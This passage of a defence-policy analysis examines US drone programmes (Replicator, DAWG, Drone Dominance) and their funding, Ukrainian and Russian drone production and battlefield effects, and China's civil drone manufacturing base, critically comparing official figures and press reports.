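Replicator's funding was also partly secret. The 2024 defence appropriation acknowledged "more than $200,000,000" for the programme but did not identify the budget lines, because they would have revealed which kinds of drone the Pentagon was buying. Hicks and Sherman add that Congress and the Pentagon had agreed to acknowledge less than the real amount. The difference was probably a few hundred million dollars at most, which is very little in an American defence budget, but foreign analysts who distrust published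 American figures can now cite Hicks, a former deputy secretary of defense, as support.

This way of communicating may deter an attack, but it does little to reassure anyone. The message reached China, where state television ran a segment on Replicator within days. Beijing learned that Washington wanted thousands of drones by August 2025 with a war against China in mind, but not how far most of them could fly, where American forces would keep them, or how many Washington would consider enough. Those facts might have shown that American aims were limited.

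### Did Replicator deliver?

Hicks and Sherman say that Replicator was on track when they left office in January 2025, but that they don't know whether it met its August goal. They quote a former military officer at DIU who left that June and said publicly in August that the Pentagon had delivered "hundreds" of systems, had "thousands more" on contract, and was still receiving them from the factory.

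The former defence official whom the Congressional Research Service cites for its figure of hundreds is probably the same person, so the two accounts should not be treated as independent. They leave opposite impressions because the Research Service mentions only the deliveries, while Hicks and Sherman also mention the contracts.

Congress's researchers also had limited information about Replicator. Members of Congress had complained that it was hard to learn about the programme, and briefings were still under way. The researchers asked whether the chosen drones could fly far enough for a war in the Pacific and cope with the weather there. The Pentagon's inspector general had begun investigating these matters in July 2024.

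Defense One's May 2026 commentary *The Pentagon's $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* is much harsher. It describes drones that had persistent technical faults, were hard to connect to existing command systems, and were too slow and expensive to make in quantity. It also claims that some of the systems considered were unfinished or existed only as concepts, and that the Pentagon never obtained software that could direct large mixed swarms. These claims are plausible but hard to check, because the commentary doesn't identify the drones that failed. The claim about software seems to conflict with the Congressional Research Service's statement that the Pentagon picked seven companies to supply it, but both could be true, because the companies may not have delivered software that worked.

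Hicks and Sherman know the most about Replicator's first 17 months, but they are judging their own work, and the Pentagon reviewed their text before publication. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Congress in 2025 that Replicator had made "enormous strides". He serves a president of the other party, so he had less reason to flatter Hicks, but he was asking for money to continue the programme.

Replicator almost certainly missed its deadline. If only hundreds of drones had arrived by June, meeting it would have required thousands more in the next two months. The programme may well have reached its goal later, since the contracts existed and the factories were working. Chinese planners, who have to look years ahead, probably cared little about the delay. It was more useful for them to learn that an American deadline, even one set by the Pentagon's second most senior official, is not a reliable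 guide to when weapons will appear.

### The successors

In late 2025 the Pentagon moved Replicator into the new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), which some officials and committees call a "working group". Press reports placed it under Special Operations Command. That December, Admiral Samuel Paparo, the head of Indo-Pacific Command, said of Replicator, "It's alive." Breaking Defense's *'It's alive'* reports that his forces were practising with the drones in simulations and in secure places outside the western Pacific.

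The successor programmes divide the work by drone size. DAWG concentrates on larger one-way attack drones, which are more likely to cover Pacific distances. Drone Dominance, which grew out of Hegseth's July 2025 memo, buys small drones like those both armies use in Ukraine.

Drone Dominance chooses its suppliers through competitions called Gauntlets, in which military operators fly companies' drones at an army base. The first, held at Fort Benning in Georgia early in 2026, led to orders for about 30,000 drones. *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) describes the second, held in Colorado, where operators made 1,858 flights with 23 models from 19 companies. All 11 models that the operators tested over long distances reached 15 kilometres, whereas only 24 per cent of the drones in the first competition managed to fly 10. The Pentagon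 then planned to buy about 60,000 drones from the best performers.

The long-distance category, which officials called "deep strike", involved a distance of 15 kilometres, little more than a tenth of the way across the Taiwan Strait. The name would sound alarming in a translated summary, despite the short distance.

The programme's goals are less clear than its test results. Harper reports that it aims for more than 200,000 drones by 2027. In December 2025 the Army announced that $1 billion would pay for about 340,000 drones over two years, or a little under $3,000 each. It expected to deliver tens of thousands in 2026 and hundreds of thousands by 2027.

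In October 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth told an Army conference that the department would be dealing with "hundreds of thousands of one-way attack systems this year" and with millions later (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*). The two Gauntlets account for about 90,000 drones, and two-thirds of those were still only planned purchases in September. Hegseth may have been counting other programmes, or orders he hoped to place. Either way, his remark is not a reliable estimate of how many drones American forces have.

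### One request under several names

At the same conference, Hegseth asked for roughly $50 billion for autonomous and robotic systems. He wanted Congress to provide it through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget measures by a simple majority. He described the money as a one-time investment to speed up production.

The press had already reported two other large figures. Defense One puts the 2027 request for DAWG at $54.6 billion, about 240 times the $225.9 million it says the group had in the 2026 budget. Oliverio reports a 2027 request of $53.6 billion for Drone Dominance. She treats the $50 billion as a separate figure and says the budget documents do not show that the two are the same money.

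All three figures probably describe much the same request. Defense One reports that only $1 billion of DAWG's $54.6 billion was in the ordinary budget and that the rest depended on reconciliation. The rest is $53.6 billion, the same amount Oliverio reports under the other name, and Hegseth's "roughly $50 billion" could be that amount rounded down. Adding the three figures together as separate programmes would give $158 billion, about three times what the Pentagon seems to have wanted.

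Oliverio's breakdown of the $53.6 billion is more informative than the total:

| Purpose | Billions of dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Buying uncrewed systems | 16.9 | 32% |
| Defences against drones | 14.4 | 27% |
| Contested logistics (supplying forces under attack) | 13.5 | 25% |
| Collaborative autonomy (getting machines to work together) | 4.5 | 8% |
| Institutions and personnel | 4.3 | 8% |

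Less than a third of the money would buy drones and similar machines. The item closest to swarm software would get $4.5 billion, which is only 8 per cent of the total but about twenty times DAWG's entire budget for the year before. According to Defense One, DAWG could take up to five years to commit the reconciliation money, so the headline sum is not a yearly rate of spending.

### What Congress has granted

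Congress has granted far less than the Pentagon requested. The last large sum was $500 million in a July 2025 reconciliation law to speed up the delivery of attritable autonomous systems, about what Replicator needed for its second year. The law also contained other money for drones, but estimates of the total differ. Senator Roger Wicker, who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, spoke of $16 billion for innovation in general, including munitions and AI. Horowitz and colleagues at the Council on Foreign Relations counted at least $7.7 billion for precise mass. Hicks and Sherman, who know which budget lines supported Replicator, estimate that between $4 billion and $8 billion went to expanding the same capabilities, and they don't expect the government ever to confirm a number.

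The prospects for the $50 billion looked poor by the end of 2026. Senators who write the spending bills had doubted since June that a second defence reconciliation bill would pass, as Novelly (2026) reported in *'A terrible risk'*. In November Mike Rogers, the Republican who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, said the $350 billion bill the administration wanted was "not going to happen". Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026) adds that he thought a smaller bill might still be possible, to cover the budget shortfall left by operations in Venezuela and Iran.

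The Senate's offer is much smaller. Its spending bill would provide $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary, *Defense, 2027*. This includes an additional $3 billion for DAWG, little more than a twentieth of the request, and $2 billion for the task force that defends American forces and bases against drones. The bill also has $42 billion for shipbuilding and $11.1 billion for buying and maintaining F-35 fighters. The notice on the committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026) shows that the bill was still a draft for the committee's use in mid-November. A House committee had approved its own version by 34 votes to 27 in June, according to Ripon Advance's *House appropriators pass Calvert's FY 2027 defense spending bill* (2026).

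| | Pentagon's request | Action by Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Replicator, first year | About $500 million | More than $200 million acknowledged in the 2024 appropriation; the real sum was larger |
| Replicator, second year | $500 million | No regular defence appropriation for 2025; $500 million for similar systems in the July 2025 law |
| DAWG, 2027 | $54.6 billion | An additional $3 billion in a Senate draft |

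The Senate Appropriations Committee objects more to the method of payment than to the drones. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, it argues that manufacturers invest when they expect steady orders, which one-time payments don't guarantee. It also notes that almost a year after the July 2025 law passed, the Pentagon had committed only half of the law's money. At that pace, the Pentagon would struggle to turn another $50 billion into drones quickly, even if Congress approved it.

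A rival could take the draft as a sign that American legislators regard drones as one useful weapon among many and want to build up gradually. But an annual budget is harder to abandon than a single large payment, so $3 billion a year for DAWG might eventually worry Beijing more than a $50 billion request that Congress never approves.

### A new military command

In July 2026 Hegseth also changed who runs these programmes by creating a central office for uncrewed systems, which took authority away from the Army, Navy and Air Force, as Scanlon (2026) reported in *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services*. This reversed the approach of Hicks, who had left the services in charge of their own purchases because she expected changes imposed by a central office to disappear when the office did.

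On 30 September Hegseth went further and proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, the highest peacetime rank in the American forces. A temporary team called Project Agincourt is preparing for it. The name refers to the 1415 battle in which English archers with cheap longbows defeated a larger French army in expensive armour. Hegseth did not mention that France went on to win the war, as Vincent (2026) points out in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

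The memo she obtained, dated 30 November, says the Pentagon will send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command working by 1 October. A new command of this kind needs a law, but the memo notes that the defense secretary can delegate his existing powers if Congress doesn't pass one. The approved mission is to build and sustain "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" while "winning the cost exchange".

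A reorganisation is better evidence of intentions than a speech, because it changes people's careers and takes power from generals. This one suggests that the Pentagon expects autonomous weapons to be a permanent part of its forces, but it is much weaker evidence of what the weapons are for. Marks (2026), the head of DAWG, told senators in *Statement by Major General Steven M. Marks* that Russia had created a special drone unit, Rubicon, with its own money, training and tactics, and gave this as a reason for America to organise in a similar way. He treated Rubicon as a dangerous step forward for Russia, and he should expect officers in Moscow and Beijing to see an American command many times its size in the same way.

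### What 25,000 systems turned out to be

In November 2026 the Defense Department, now also called the Department of War, announced that it had delivered more than 25,000 systems that year to Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. Someone following Hegseth's speeches might have concluded that the promised mass of attack drones had arrived.

Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026) gives the department's breakdown:

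| Type of system | Number delivered | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-drone systems | More than 24,000 | 94% |
| One-way attack drones | More than 1,300 | 5% |
| Uncrewed boats and underwater vehicles | More than 100 | Under 1% |

Treating the total number of systems as a count of attack drones would overstate the number of attack drones nearly twentyfold. The figure of 24,000 counter-drone systems is also hard to interpret, because the term can mean an interceptor, a jammer or a sensor, and the department did not say how many of each it had sent. The average cost doesn't reveal the mix either. The $782 million total works out to about $31,000 per system, but that average could combine cheap jammers with boats costing far more.

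These systems went to a region where Iranian drones had been attacking American forces, so one would expect a large share of defences. The department says it will expand deliveries to the Pacific and Europe, where the mix could be quite different. The 1,300 attack drones are still the best public figure for what one American command received in 2026, and that is far below hundreds of thousands.

### What an outsider could infer

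Most of this evidence points to limited aims, though some of it is weaker than it looks. For example, the money for counter-drone systems suggests worry about other countries' drones, but the systems could also protect an advancing American force, as Egypt's anti-aircraft missiles protected its advancing troops in 1973.

An analyst can learn more from the drones' range than from their number. Drone Dominance is buying more drones than DAWG, but they fly only about 15 kilometres. A stockpile of a million would matter a great deal to an army trying to land on a defended coast, but would do nothing to a missile base in western China. DAWG's larger drones are the ones that could threaten the mainland, and the Pentagon has published neither their ranges nor their numbers. A Chinese analyst with limited time should therefore largely ignore the famous figure of 340,000 and try to find out about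 the long-range drones, which are far fewer.

Official language is the least reliable guide to whether the United States is seeking decisive superiority. The word "dominance" appears in the name of a programme that buys drones for less than $3,000 each. *U.S. military debuts new Task Force Easy* (Vincent, 2026) also uses it, to describe an ambition for "adaptation dominance". Hegseth's grandest phrase, "technological and military dominance on the battlefield for decades to come", referred to Project Meridian, a study of future warfare led by Elon Musk, the weapons manufacturer Palmer Luckey and the politician Newt Gingrich. In the same speech, described in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), he said the lesson of Ukraine was that no single type of drone wins wars.

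General Marks's testimony would worry a rival more. He told senators that the opportunity offered by AI and autonomy "will secure a generational military advantage" for the United States if it acts with purpose. Marks runs the programme, and his claim that AI could bring a lasting lead over everyone else comes fairly close to the language of decisive superiority. But he was speaking to the people who control his budget, at a hearing on reviving American drone manufacturers, and promising only a modest advantage would probably have brought him less money.

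Paparo, who would command American forces in a Pacific war, described a narrower aim. He said that in some places they need not win control of the air or the sea: "All you need do is deny it to another." He argued that cheap drones had made assault harder and would help a state trying to stop others from changing borders by force. On the same stage, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that America had to be "dominant" in both large and small drones. Paparo's version fits the purchases better, but it also suits an American audience that wants to hear that Taiwan can be defended, so Beijing has no reason to take it on trust.

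The purchases of small drones look like ordinary competition modelled on Ukraine's example. The larger drones are meant for a war in the western Pacific, and China would be right to consider them a threat in that theatre. Nothing in the public budgets or orders suggests that the United States is building a drone force to find and destroy Chinese or Russian nuclear weapons. But such a programme would probably be secret, and the Pentagon has already hidden part of the budget of a much less sensitive one.

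## Ukraine: production figures and combat results

The war in Ukraine shows more clearly than any other what large numbers of cheap drones achieve against a major army. Ukraine has been using millions of them against Russia, which makes about as many. Most of the figures come from the two governments, though, and both have reasons to exaggerate.

### From 50,000 a month to a claimed 10 million a year

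Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine produced over 50,000 FPV drones in December* (2023) reported that Ukraine expected to make just over 50,000 FPV drones that month and that President Volodymyr Zelensky had promised a million for 2024. Ukraine exceeded that target, although December's rate would have yielded only about 600,000 in a year. In *Rustem Umerov* (2024), the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine counted more than 1.5 million FPV drones produced and assembled in 2024. The figure usually given for drones of all kinds that year is 2.2 million.

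The ministry's own deliveries were much smaller. They had reached 1.2 million by December 2024, with about 100,000 more due before the new year, according to Ukrinform's *Ukrainian forces receive 1.2 million drones since year-start*. The government had signed contracts for 1.6 million, according to OSW's *Game of drones* (2025), a detailed study of the industry by a Polish think tank. Purchases by volunteers and army units, and drones still in warehouses, probably account for much of the difference between production and deliveries.

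Ukraine's defence ministry said in April 2026 that the country had made more than 4 million drones in 2025, according to *Ukraine Eyes Drone Production Topping 7 Million Units* (Wall, 2026). *Ukraine's Armed Forces obtain 3 million FPV drones in 2025* (Hubina, 2025) reported that the armed forces expected to have received 3 million FPV drones by the end of that year, 2.4 million of them through the state's Defence Procurement Agency.

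The figures for 2026 are harder to interpret. In January a deputy defence minister announced a plan for more than 7 million drones. In July Zelensky said "we are producing 10 million drones a year" and that this would rise to 20 million (President of Ukraine's *The President* (2026)). The 10 million figure first appeared when Denys Shmyhal, then defence minister, told Ukraine's allies that the country could make that many in 2026 if they paid for them, according to UNN's *Ukraine needs more drones to hold the front line*. Zelensky had also said in June 2025 that Ukraine could build about 8 million unmanned systems a year but lacked the money (Janes 2025). Output that year was roughly half that.

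Zelensky gave the 10 million figure as a rate of production, but TechRadar's *Ukraine confirms it will produce 10 million drones in 2026* (2026) treats it as manufacturing capacity in its text and as the year's output in its headline. Factories that reached that rate in July could still make well under 10 million drones by the end of the year.

| Year | Planned or possible | Contracted by the state | Produced | Delivered to the forces |
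|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | | | 800,000 | |
| 2024 | 1 million FPV drones promised | 1.6 million | 2.2 million | 1.2 million by December, through the ministry |
| 2025 | Capacity of about 8 million | | More than 4 million | 3 million FPV drones |
| 2026 | More than 7 million planned | FPV contracts 54% above all of 2025 by October | A rate of 10 million a year, by the president's account in July | FPV deliveries up almost 3.7 times by October |

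The 2023 figure comes from Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026*.

### Headlines that turn deliveries into production

The 3 million FPV drones Shmyhal announced for 2025 were the number the armed forces had received. Euromaidan Press' *Battlefield math is changing in Ukraine* (2025) reported this correctly in its text, but under a headline about a surge in "drone output" and a subheading that Ukraine had "produced 3 million FPV drones". Treating deliveries as production did little harm for that year, because output was also growing fast.

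A later and worse example is *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026), published in October 2026. The ministry statement it described contained no production figure. The ministry had said that deliveries of FPV drones had grown almost 3.7 times, a rise of about 270 per cent, so the headline mistook deliveries for production and gave the wrong percentage.

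The ministry's statement, quoted at length in Ukrinform's *Із початку року Міноборони законтрактувало на 300% більше БПЛА* (2026), was confusing. According to it, the procurement agency had contracted 300 per cent more drones than in all of 2025, yet its FPV contracts were up by only 54 per cent. FPV drones had made up the largest share of contracts in the first half of the year, so the total number of drones seems unlikely to have quadrupled. The 300 per cent may refer to money. The ministry also didn't say which period of 2025 it was comparing deliveries with. It was probably the same months, because 3.7 times the agency's 2.4 million for the whole of 2025 would be nearly 9 million FPV drones in about nine months, more than even the rate Zelensky claimed.

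A Russian analyst who read only the headlines would overestimate Ukraine's growth, and an American analyst might overestimate how much an ally could supply. Both could avoid the mistake using public information.

### How Ukraine makes and buys drones

More than 160 Ukrainian companies make FPV drones, with a combined capacity of over 8 million a year, according to the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026). Forty-one new aerospace companies registered in 2022, 132 in 2023 and 183 in 2024, and OSW attributes nearly all of this growth to drones. Early in the war the state supplied too few drones, so volunteers raised money and assembled them in home workshops. Because production is spread across so many producers, Russia can't stop it by bombing a few factories. The drawback is that Ukraine's drone units use more than 250 models,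 with uneven quality and different operating procedures.

The state is now the main customer. In 2024 it paid 114 billion hryvnias for the 1.6 million drones it contracted, or a little under $2,000 each, although that average includes models much more expensive than FPVs. In the first half of 2026 the procurement agency signed drone contracts worth 333.6 billion hryvnias, roughly $7.5 billion and twice as much as a year earlier, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Drone contracts totaling more than UAH 333 billion signed for the military* (2026). OSW reports that the 2025 budget set aside 775 billion hryvnias for Ukrainian-made drones. That sum probably covered other weapons too, since the ministry's comparison implies drone contracts of only about 167 billion in the first half of 2025.

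Ukraine also uses combat results to choose what to buy. Soldiers record their drone strikes, and a unit earns electronic points for each confirmed hit. It can exchange the points for drones and other equipment on an online marketplace. Since March 2026 the ministry has also combined data from the points system with other combat records to rank drone models. The General Staff uses this ranking, along with units' requests, to decide what the agency should buy. Units can also order directly through a second marketplace, DOT-Chain Defence, which delivers in-stock goods in nine days on average.

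This lets manufacturers learn quickly what works. Replicator's team, by contrast, considered it an achievement to cut the first stages of American procurement to a few months. But certification rules introduced in December 2024 slowed Ukraine's purchases and, in OSW's view, exposed them to corruption. The government also still places most contracts in secret.

Moving fast hasn't always led Ukraine to the right design. Ukrainian units had drones guided through fibre-optic cable in 2023. The cable unwinds behind the drone and carries the operator's signal, so radio jamming can't interrupt it. Ukraine abandoned the idea in favour of AI guidance. Russia fielded its first fibre-optic drones in the summer of 2024 and used them in large numbers from early 2025, and Ukraine then had to catch up. By the time of the 2026 production plan, some Russian units used fibre-optic cable for 30 to 50 per cent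 of their FPV drones, compared with about 15 per cent in Ukraine's forces.

Ukraine assembles far more drones than it manufactures from scratch. The ministry said that 96.2 per cent of the drones supplied in 2024 were Ukrainian-made, but Ukrainian firms later met only about a quarter of the need for flight controllers and 14 per cent for electric motors, and China was still a critical supplier of parts. Even so, Ukraine increased its output about fivefold in two years under daily bombardment, so a rival's small drone force could grow quickly.

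### Long-range drones

There are far fewer long-range drones, but they matter more to a distant rival. Ukraine's defense ministry delivered 6,000 deep-strike drones in 2024, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian Defense Ministry delivers over 1.2 million drones to defenders in 2024*. In August 2026 Zelensky set a goal of 1,000 drones a day "for long-range strikes against Russia" and said that Ukraine was averaging 300.

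He didn't specify what the figure of 300 referred to. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026) refers to launches in its headline but to production in its opening sentence. The two rates may be close, since Ukraine fires its drones soon after making them. Clément Molin, a French analyst who compared official statements from both sides, put launches at 237 a day in April. In a July speech, Zelensky mentioned "five hundred of our drones a day", which may have referred to the heaviest days.

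Russia's defence ministry claimed to have shot down more than 39,000 Ukrainian long-range drones over about the first half of 2026, or roughly 200 a day (Euromaidan Press' *Russian MoD claims it shot down nearly 40,000 Ukrainian long-range drones* (2026)). This is consistent with Molin's estimate but doesn't independently confirm it, because he relied partly on Russian statements.

These attacks affected people far from the front. At the end of August, Russia was producing about 80,000 tonnes of petrol a day against domestic demand of about 115,000, according to a Reuters report cited by Militarnyi. Some regions restricted sales. Zelensky said Russia had begun importing petrol for the first time.

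### Russia's output

Russian figures have the same problems. In 2024, President Vladimir Putin spoke of plans for 1.4 million drones that year, according to The Moscow Times (2026). That July his defence minister claimed a rate of nearly 4,000 FPV drones a day (Janes, 2024), which would be just under 1.5 million a year. In June 2026 First Deputy Prime Minister Denis Manturov said that Russian firms could supply more than 15,000 a day, according to the state news agency TASS. Fifteen thousand a day would be about 5.5 million a year, but Manturov was describing what firms could supply, not actual deliveries.

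Ukraine gives higher figures for Russian production. General Oleksandr Syrskyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, cited military intelligence that Russia planned to make 7.3 million FPV drones in 2026, or 20,000 a day (Romanenko (2026), *Russia deploying additional forces to counter Ukrainian UAVs*). He also mentioned 7.8 million warheads, but these are drone parts and shouldn't be added to that total. Ukraine's General Staff put the 2026 plan about 3 million above Russia's 2025 output, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia plans millions of FPV drones this year* (2026). That implies Russia made just over 4 million in 2025, about as many as Ukraine made of all types. Ukrainian officials may be exaggerating to win more aid, or Russia may have planned to keep expanding production after Manturov spoke.

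The two countries' long-range programmes are also similar in size. NV's *Russia's missile stockpile steady at pre-autumn levels despite wave of strikes* (2026) cites an estimate by Ukrainian military intelligence that Russia makes 10,000 drones a month, or about 330 a day. That fits the Russian order of more than 100,000 for the year reported in Katola's *Russia replaces its missiles as fast as it fires them* (2026). Syrskyi earlier put Russian production at over 400 a day (Ukrinform, *Syrskyi*). Some of these counts may include the cheap decoys Russia sends with its armed drones.

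The war in Ukraine is therefore a contest between two mass producers of drones. By 2026 Russia was building them at about the same pace as Ukraine, though in 2024 a foreign observer might have wondered whether Ukraine was opening up a lead. The Kyiv Independent's *Russia 'ripping off' Ukraine's drone forces success, Unmanned Systems Forces commander says* (2026) reports that Russia was also copying the way Ukraine organises its drone forces. The commander put Russia's drone troops at 114,000 in May, up from 86,000 at the start of the year.

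### Casualties, hits and misses

Nobody seriously disputes that drones now cause most of the losses at the front, but the percentages are less solid than they look.

| Claim | Where it comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Drones cause 70–80% of Russian casualties | A March 2025 New York Times article, cited by OSW | It relied on Ukrainian officials and commanders |
| FPV drones cause 60% of Russian losses | Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council, January 2026 | The council published no method with the figure |
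| Drones destroy more than 80% of enemy targets | Zelensky, January 2026 | Drones film their own hits, and artillery doesn't |
| Drones destroy nearly 85% of targets on the front line | OSW, citing an interview with a French general | The interview's own headline has 80% |

The best evidence is probably the record kept for the points system. The President of Ukraine (2026) said that drones struck nearly 820,000 targets in 2025, each one recorded. Video makes it difficult to invent a hit, but it doesn't always show whether a soldier died or a vehicle was beyond repair, and units have an incentive to claim as much as the rules allow. In 2026 the new defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, reported more than 800,000 further targets and about 167,000 Russians killed or seriously wounded.

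OSW estimates that 60 to 80 per cent of FPV strikes fail to destroy their target, so an army needs between two and a half and five drones for each success. Ukraine's official totals for 2025, three million FPV drones delivered and 820,000 targets struck, give a similar ratio of about 3.7 drones per target. The comparison is rough, because reusable bombers made some of the strikes and many of the FPV drones delivered that year were still unused at the end of it, but it suggests that Ukraine's hit count is not wildly inflated.

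OSW also repeats a claim that Ukrainian drones' accuracy rose from 30 per cent in 2022 to 70 per cent in 2024, and an estimate that jamming disabled up to 75 per cent of both sides' drones in 2024. The two figures can't both be true of the same flights. The 70 per cent may describe drones that reach the target area with a working radio link, and the 75 per cent may apply to the worst sectors. Losses on this scale explain the interest in fibre-optic cable and terminal guidance. They also explain why both countries need millions of drones, since many of them replace drones that failed.

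Drones have also become useful for defending against other drones. Zelensky said in July 2026 that Ukrainian interceptors were shooting down at least 90 per cent of Shaheds, and one charity that buys interceptors says they cost under $2,000 each. If these figures are right, they support Garfinkel and Dafoe's idea that defence can recover once defenders have enough drones. The recovery may not last, since by late August Zelensky was asking for many more interceptors to deal with jet-powered Shaheds.

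### A wider danger zone and a slow front

Soldiers call the strip where drones can find and attack almost anything that moves the "kill zone". In 2025 Ukraine aimed to make it 10 to 15 kilometres deep. In January 2026 the deputy defence minister said that it reached up to 20 kilometres and that the next goal was 100, according to RBC-Ukraine (2026). He was describing his own forces' success, but both armies have had to pull tanks and artillery back by several kilometres, which is some evidence for his claim. Ukraine's defence minister also complained that older artillery shells lack the range to be useful from outside the zone, as Petrov (2026) reported in *Ukrainian Defence Minister outlines UAV interception gains and capability shortfalls*.

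The zone helps a defender who is short of soldiers. Ukrainian military sources told OSW that about a dozen drone operators can hold several kilometres of front that once needed dozens of men in trenches. The zone also slows attackers and increases their losses. Russian troops took Avdiivka in February 2024 and claimed Pokrovsk, about 45 kilometres to the north-west, in December 2025. That is an average of about 70 metres a day along one of Russia's main lines of advance.

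Drones are not the only reason for that. Russia needed about ten months to capture Bakhmut in 2022 and 2023, before either side had drones in such numbers, and minefields and trenches still slow attacks. Drones also haven't stopped the Russian advance. OSW reports that the front has gradually moved to within about 12 kilometres of Kramatorsk, one of the main cities that Ukraine still holds in the Donetsk region. Russian FPV drones can already attack the city from that distance.

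### Have drones revolutionised war?

Horowitz's case for precise mass is that cheap commercial electronics let an army put guidance into weapons it expects to lose, and replace those weapons faster than an enemy can replace tanks or aircraft. Ukraine's experience fits this argument, since the country adopted FPV drones in 2023 as a substitute for artillery shells, which were running out.

Antonio Calcara and four co-authors set out the sceptical case in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022). They used evidence from the wars in Syria and Libya and the 2020 war between Armenia and Azerbaijan to test three popular claims: that drones give attackers the advantage, that they let weak states match strong ones, and that they make close combat unnecessary. In their account, air warfare is a contest in which aircraft try to avoid detection and air defences try to detect them, and drones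 are no exception. The larger drones in those wars were slow and easy to shoot down, and they did well mostly against air defences that were old or badly organised.

The fighting since then has largely supported Calcara and his co-authors on attack and defence. Both armies have millions of drones, but neither has returned to rapid conquest. The paper's idea of a contest between hiding and finding has also held up well, because each side has countered the other's drones with jamming, armour, interceptors and design changes. Infantry still has to take and hold ground, though with fewer soldiers and in smaller groups.

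The sceptics' case is weaker on cheap drones. Being easy to shoot down is a serious fault in an aircraft that costs millions of dollars, but tolerable in one that costs a few hundred or a few thousand. Ukraine loses three or four FPV drones for each target it hits and still regards them as a bargain. Drones have also helped the weaker side more than the sceptics expected. They let Ukraine make up for some of its shortages of shells and soldiers, although they helped less as Russia built up its own drone force.

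The record also poses a problem for Horowitz's idea of "precise mass". If most FPV drones miss, "precise" describes the successful ones better than the whole stock, and large numbers partly make up for poor reliability. Horowitz can fairly answer that cost per target matters more to a commander than each drone's success rate. His prediction that precise mass would spread and become routine has come true on both sides of the front, and it doesn't depend on precise mass having won the war.

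The evidence so far gives little support to the stronger claim that large numbers of drones bring decisive results. Ukraine's output grew about fivefold between 2023 and 2025, and Russia's also grew, but neither country achieved a breakthrough. Long-range strikes caused fuel shortages in Russia, but the war went on into the autumn of 2026.

A temporary lead in quality seems to have achieved more than a large increase in numbers. In early 2025 Russia had many fibre-optic drones and Ukraine had almost none. OSW considers this one of the key advantages that helped Russia drive Ukrainian forces out of Russia's Kursk region, which they had invaded in August 2024. It was a significant local victory. Ukraine's army received its first fibre-optic drones in April, and the advantage began to narrow. A rival worried about decisive superiority should therefore pay more attention to a sudden improvement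 that it can't quickly copy than to another million drones of a familiar kind.

### How far the lessons travel

Ukraine's front is more than 1,200 kilometres long and full of minefields and fortifications, which OSW argues force Russian troops to move in small, scattered groups that are easy targets for drones. A war over Taiwan would begin with ships crossing open water, where soldiers can't dig in and a small warhead may do little damage to a large vessel. Most FPV drones couldn't reach the crossing from either side's main bases, so the number of FPV drones in Ukraine is almost useless for predicting the result. Ukraine's experience with long-range drones, sea drones and interceptors is more relevant.

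The war in Ukraine is between two well-equipped drone forces, so it also does not show what one such force would do to an enemy without its own drones, jammers or fibre-optic cable. The months when Russia had the better drones in Kursk suggest that the result could be much more one-sided. A planner in Beijing or Washington might reasonably fear falling that far behind, even after watching the stalemate in Ukraine.

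Ukraine began making drones by the million because Russian troops were on its land and it was short of shells. It uses nearly all of them. Apart from the strikes on Russia's nuclear bombers, its drone campaign gives Moscow little reason to think Ukraine is seeking general dominance.

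## China's drone manufacturing base

Many of the drones that Russia and Ukraine use against each other contain Chinese motors, batteries and electronics. China also has the world's largest civil drone industry, which sells mostly to photographers, farmers, surveyors and hobbyists. Rivals assessing the threat from Chinese drones therefore have to consider factories that could make weapons as well as the weapons China already has.

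### How many drones China makes

DJI, based in Shenzhen, is the dominant company. *The U.S. Aerial Drone Market*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that DJI "reportedly" controls around 90 per cent of the global commercial market for small drones. The figure covers only the commercial market, so it leaves out most of the FPV drones that Ukrainian and Russian firms assemble for their armies.

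Export figures are firmer. China exported 3.289 million drones, worth $2.117 billion, in the first nine months of 2025, according to *中国无人驾驶航空器贸易月度监测报告* (2025), a monthly trade report from the Digital Economy Laboratory at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing. The average value was about $640 per drone, roughly the price of a small camera drone. China exported 46 per cent more drones than in the same period of 2024, and at the same monthly rate, exports for the whole of 2025 would have been about 4.4 million.

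China's register of civil drones coincidentally held almost the same number at the end of 2025, nearly 3.29 million, up 51 per cent in a year, according to the People's Government of Hunan Province's *China's Registered UAVs Jump 51 Pct in 2025* (2026). Without its label, either figure could be mistaken for annual production. Xinhua's *China's low-altitude equipment sector grows fast during 2021-2025* (2026) reports more than 5.29 million registered units from an industry of 1,081 companies. That total may include drones that their owners have since lost or scrapped.

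China's civil register grew by about 1.1 million drones in 2025. Adding a year's exports gives a rough production estimate of 5.5 million civil drones. The true number could be higher, because a drone that replaces a scrapped one doesn't enlarge the register, or lower, because some owners register old drones late. Even so, China's civil industry probably made more drones in 2025 than Ukraine, which made just over 4 million while at war. Most Chinese drones go to customers who expect to keep them for years.

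Some of these machines are much bigger than a camera drone. DJI's farming division shipped more than 200,000 drones worldwide between January and mid-November 2025, and over 320,000 of its drones were in use in China, according to Xinhua's *DJI Agriculture reports strong 2025 performance* (2025). Farmers use them to treat crops. The largest new model can also move supplies around orchards and big fields, and an army could use it to carry ammunition.

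### The claim of a billion drones a year

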